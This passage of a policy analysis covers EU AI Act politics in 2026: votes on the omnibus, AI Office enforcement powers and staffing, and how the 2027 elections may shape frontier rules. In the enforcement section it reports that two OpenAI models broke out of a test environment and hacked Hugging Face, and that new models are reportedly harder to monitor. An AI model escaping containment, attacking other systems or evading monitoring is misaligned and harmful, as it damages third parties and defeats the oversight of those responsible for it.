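Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from three groups on the right that wanted to weaken the Act further. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ECR thought the bill did too little to simplify the rules, and that Renew and the other two right-wing groups agreed. The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Most Greens voted for the bill anyway, while most of the Left voted against it.

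Neither vote shows how much support the frontier rules have, because in 2024 they were a small part of a very long law, and the omnibus hardly changed them.

The groups' views on stricter rules became clearer in a debate on 22 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked other companies. The Socialists and Greens wanted to revive the liability directive. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of models, and urged the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish center-right MEP who had helped steer the omnibus through the Parliament, accused supporters of more regulation of living on a different planet.

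But Kokalari does not represent the whole center-right. Soares reports that the German conservative Axel Voss called for mandatory testing before AI systems go on sale and for international inspections like those for nuclear material. On 12 November MEPs passed a resolution that called for, among other things, an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution isn't binding, and MEPs find it easier to ask for a treaty than to agree on a new EU law.

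### Enforcement since August

The Commission now has more power over frontier developers than any American state. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October, about 40 people worked on AI safety there, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

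The first serious case arose in July, before the enforcement powers took effect, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Even with those powers, the AI Office might not have been able to do much, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited by Uuk.

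Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents some of the developers and had found the officials very cooperative until then. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

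Three safety groups, two MEPs and several researchers then wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, a ban on sales.

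In September 2026, Commission President von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada and Britain, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). But later that month, she and the other commissioners had still not decided whether to tighten regulation, since Europe could suffer economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. British ministers give much the same reason for waiting.

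### The elections of 2027

France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, and Macron can't run again. Italy, Spain and Poland are also due to vote by the end of that year. Together these four countries have almost half the EU's population.

French politicians have moved further from the consensus on AI rules than most. In 2024, 65 of the 73 French MEPs who voted supported the AI Act. Only one abstained, so almost all of the far-right National Rally's members must have been in favor. In June 2026, just seven French MEPs voted for the omnibus and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the National Rally's group refused to back the compromise, while most of Macron's allies in Renew and most French Socialists abstained. Renew and the Socialists probably had opposite reasons. Renew thought the bill did too little for business, while Socialists in other countries have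 mostly wanted stronger rules.

French parties on the left and right want technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on American companies. This goal could weaken or strengthen frontier regulation. A president who wants French AI to succeed could ask for lighter rules for Mistral, as Macron did in 2023, or demand strict enforcement against OpenAI and Google. The Act's threshold allows both, as long as French models stay below it. Macron also announced €109 billion of AI investment in France in February 2025, most of it private, and any successor will be reluctant to drive it away.

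The parties differ more clearly over jobs if they follow the pattern Chueri and Törnberg found, in which the radical left wants to restrict AI and the radical right mostly welcomes it. A National Rally victory built on anger about living costs would then be unlikely to bring stricter AI rules, though the party might support measures aimed at American companies.

No new president could repeal the frontier rules alone. Repeal would need a proposal from the Commission, a majority of MEPs and the support of 15 governments, and neither the Parliament nor the Commission will change before 2029. The four countries voting in 2027 could together block a new law, but that would leave the existing rules in place. The 2027 elections are therefore more likely to prevent stronger rules, or to lead governments to press the Commission to treat companies leniently, than to remove the existing rules.

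### Whether distance protected the rules

The EU's experience gives some support to the idea that catastrophic-risk rules do better when lawmakers face less pressure from voters. MEPs could add duties that few people had asked for without fearing an advertising campaign like the one against Alex Bores in New York. Britain's government, which won an election after promising similar rules, still hasn't introduced them.

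However, the location of the companies explains more than the rules' distance from voters. The high-risk rules, which governments delayed, would have applied to banks, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state. The systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. France and Germany fought those rules in 2023, when they thought they had serious frontier developers of their own, even though the rules were as distant from voters then as they are now. By 2026 Germany's Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete with the largest models, so Germany had less to protect. If Mistral or another European company got close to the frontier, the pressure to loosen the rules would probably return.

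Distance from voters did more harm to enforcement than to the law itself. A law can stay on the books without anyone defending it, but the AI Office needs staff and political backing to take on companies that the US government supports. The hacks of 2026 gave the rules some defenders, including Voss on the center-right, but they acted out of alarm at the hacks, not because voters had asked them to. The next European election is in June 2029, so an MEP who neglects the AI Office's budget faces no electoral consequences until then, and probably few even then.
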